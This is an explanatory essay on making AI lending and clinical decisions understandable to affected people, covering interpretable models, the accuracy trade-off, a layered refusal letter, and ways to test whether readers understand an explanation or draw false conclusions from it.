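Passing the test also doesn't mean the model is good. For one dataset, the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation in the outcome, yet 90% of the attempts to describe them succeeded. This is appropriate for a test of faithfulness, since an accurate account of a bad model can help people see that the model is bad.

A lender could run a version of this test with people by showing a draft letter to a colleague who doesn't know the rule and asking her to decide all eight kinds of application. With "Your income is too low", she would know to refuse the four with low incomes, but she would probably approve Ben. If she gets any case wrong that an applicant might act on, the letter needs another sentence.

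### Using a model that people can read

A lender would not need an approximate explanation of its model if the model were simple enough to show in full. Cynthia Rudin made this case for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 paper. One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use.

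Rudin argues that this is common. Many models usually perform almost equally well on the same data, and she thinks such a group typically includes at least one that people can understand. Researchers call the group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If she is right, a lender that uses an opaque model could often find an understandable one that performs almost as well by looking harder.

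Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones in some fields but not all. Engineers tried for decades to write useful features by hand for recognizing images and processing language, but their systems performed poorly. Neural networks did much better once they could learn their own features from large amounts of data. Crook and colleagues infer that some tasks depend on patterns too complex for a simple model to use. For example, people recognize faces easily, but nobody has managed to express that ability as a short set of rules about pixels.

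Crook and colleagues also think Rudin is too pessimistic about explaining opaque models. Researchers can test some explanation methods for faithfulness. In one test, they scramble what an image classifier has learned and check whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it cannot depend on what the classifier learned. Some methods pass and others fail. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation may be enough to expose a fault, and may even work better than a complete one whose detail makes the fault hard to see.

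The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the task. Rudin's claim is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as income and debts, where she reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and least convincing for images and free text. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on past loans and comparing their mistakes on loans that neither has seen. If the simple model gets an extra 1% of cases wrong, a lender with 10,000 applicants makes 100 more mistakes. It then has to weigh these against the mistakes that applicants and staff could catch because they can read the simple model's rule.

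A readable model still needs a good explanation. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' 2024 experiment drew false conclusions from models with only three or seven inputs, even when they could see the whole structure. A hospital's set of rules can also be too long for a patient to read.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes a system that applies explicit medical rules to a patient's data and records each step. Any text it generates may state only what those steps support. Das checked 20,160 records covering 6,720 patients and found that every one documented the steps completely. Das notes that this makes the system easy to audit but does not show that its conclusions are medically correct or useful. The study did not test whether patients or doctors understood the text.

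### A layered letter to Ana

The lender's rule is simple enough to show whole, so it can give Ana all of it in an order that suits her. Suppose that a high income means at least £35,000 a year and low debts mean less than £8,000. The letter could have three layers:

| Layer | Text | What Ana can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | "To be approved, you would have needed a higher income and either lower debts or a guarantor." | Avoid applying again with only a better salary |
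| Her own case | "Our records show that you earn £24,000, owe £11,000 and have no guarantor. We need an income of at least £35,000, and either debts below £8,000 or a guarantor. We used no other information about you." | Correct a mistake, or work out how far she has to go |
| Further questions | A form that applies the rule to any figures she enters, the date when the lender will next review its limits, and a person to contact | Test a plan, or challenge the decision |

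The order of the short answer matters, even when the facts are the same. If the lender wrote "We refused you because your income is too low" and then added a warning about debts, any applicants who read only the first sentence would miss the warning and make the mistake it was meant to prevent. A single sentence with all three facts avoids this problem. It also explains why the lender said no rather than yes, which is probably what most refused applicants want to know.

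The middle layer gives the figures that the short answer leaves out. Under the EU judgment in CK's case, Ana is entitled to understand which of her data the lender used, so the lender should print this layer in the same letter instead of putting it behind a link. She should have to look further only if she wants the last layer.

If the lender's model used four thousand facts, the lender could keep the layers but would have to change the wording. "You would have needed" implies that there is no other way to get the loan, which the lender couldn't know without testing every combination. It could truthfully write "One way to be approved would be to earn £35,000 and owe less than £8,000" if it had rerun the model with those figures and everything else unchanged. It would also have to check that Ana could make these changes without altering other facts the model uses, such as her length of employment.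 The form would then be more useful than any description of the model, because it would run the model on each plan Ana wanted to try.

### Testing what people learn and what they wrongly infer

Researchers who design explanations of AI decisions seldom check whether people understand them. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* describes a review by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory of 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation, and 126, or 0.7%, backed up their claims with tests on people. The reviewers had expected 30% to 40%.

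The 0.7% figure may overstate the problem. The total probably includes mathematical papers and tools for engineers that were never claimed to help ordinary listeners, and a search for mentions of human evaluation can miss studies that use other words. But even if only one paper in ten included such a claim, only about 7% of those papers would have a test with people.

A test can also ask the wrong thing. If researchers ask only whether people understood what an explanation states, they will miss the conclusions that people draw from what it leaves out. Xuan and colleagues' 2025 paper lists both for ten kinds of explanation. A feature-importance chart, for example, shows how much each fact matters overall but not how the facts interact. A lender could use such a list to write questions for both purposes. For the short answer in Ana's letter, they might be:

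| Question | Correct answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Would a higher income alone have been enough? | No | What she learned |
| Would a higher income and a guarantor have been enough? | Yes | What she learned |
| Did the lender consider her age? | The sentence doesn't tell her | What she wrongly inferred |
| Will the same limits apply next year? | The sentence doesn't tell her | What she wrongly inferred |

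Every question should offer "the letter doesn't tell me" as an answer. One group of readers should see the refusal without the explanation, because some people will believe that lenders consider age regardless of what the letter contains. Comparing this group with readers who saw the explanation shows how much the explanation added to people's knowledge and to their false beliefs.

To see how many readers notice mistakes, some of the letters should be about decisions that went wrong, for example because the lender recorded £11,000 of debts for someone who owes £1,100.

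A lender with many applicants could test a new explanation letter against its old one fairly cheaply. If 60% of readers draw a false conclusion from the old letter and 40% from the new one, about 100 readers of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The lender should report correct answers and false conclusions separately, because a new letter could increase both, and a single average score might then show no change.
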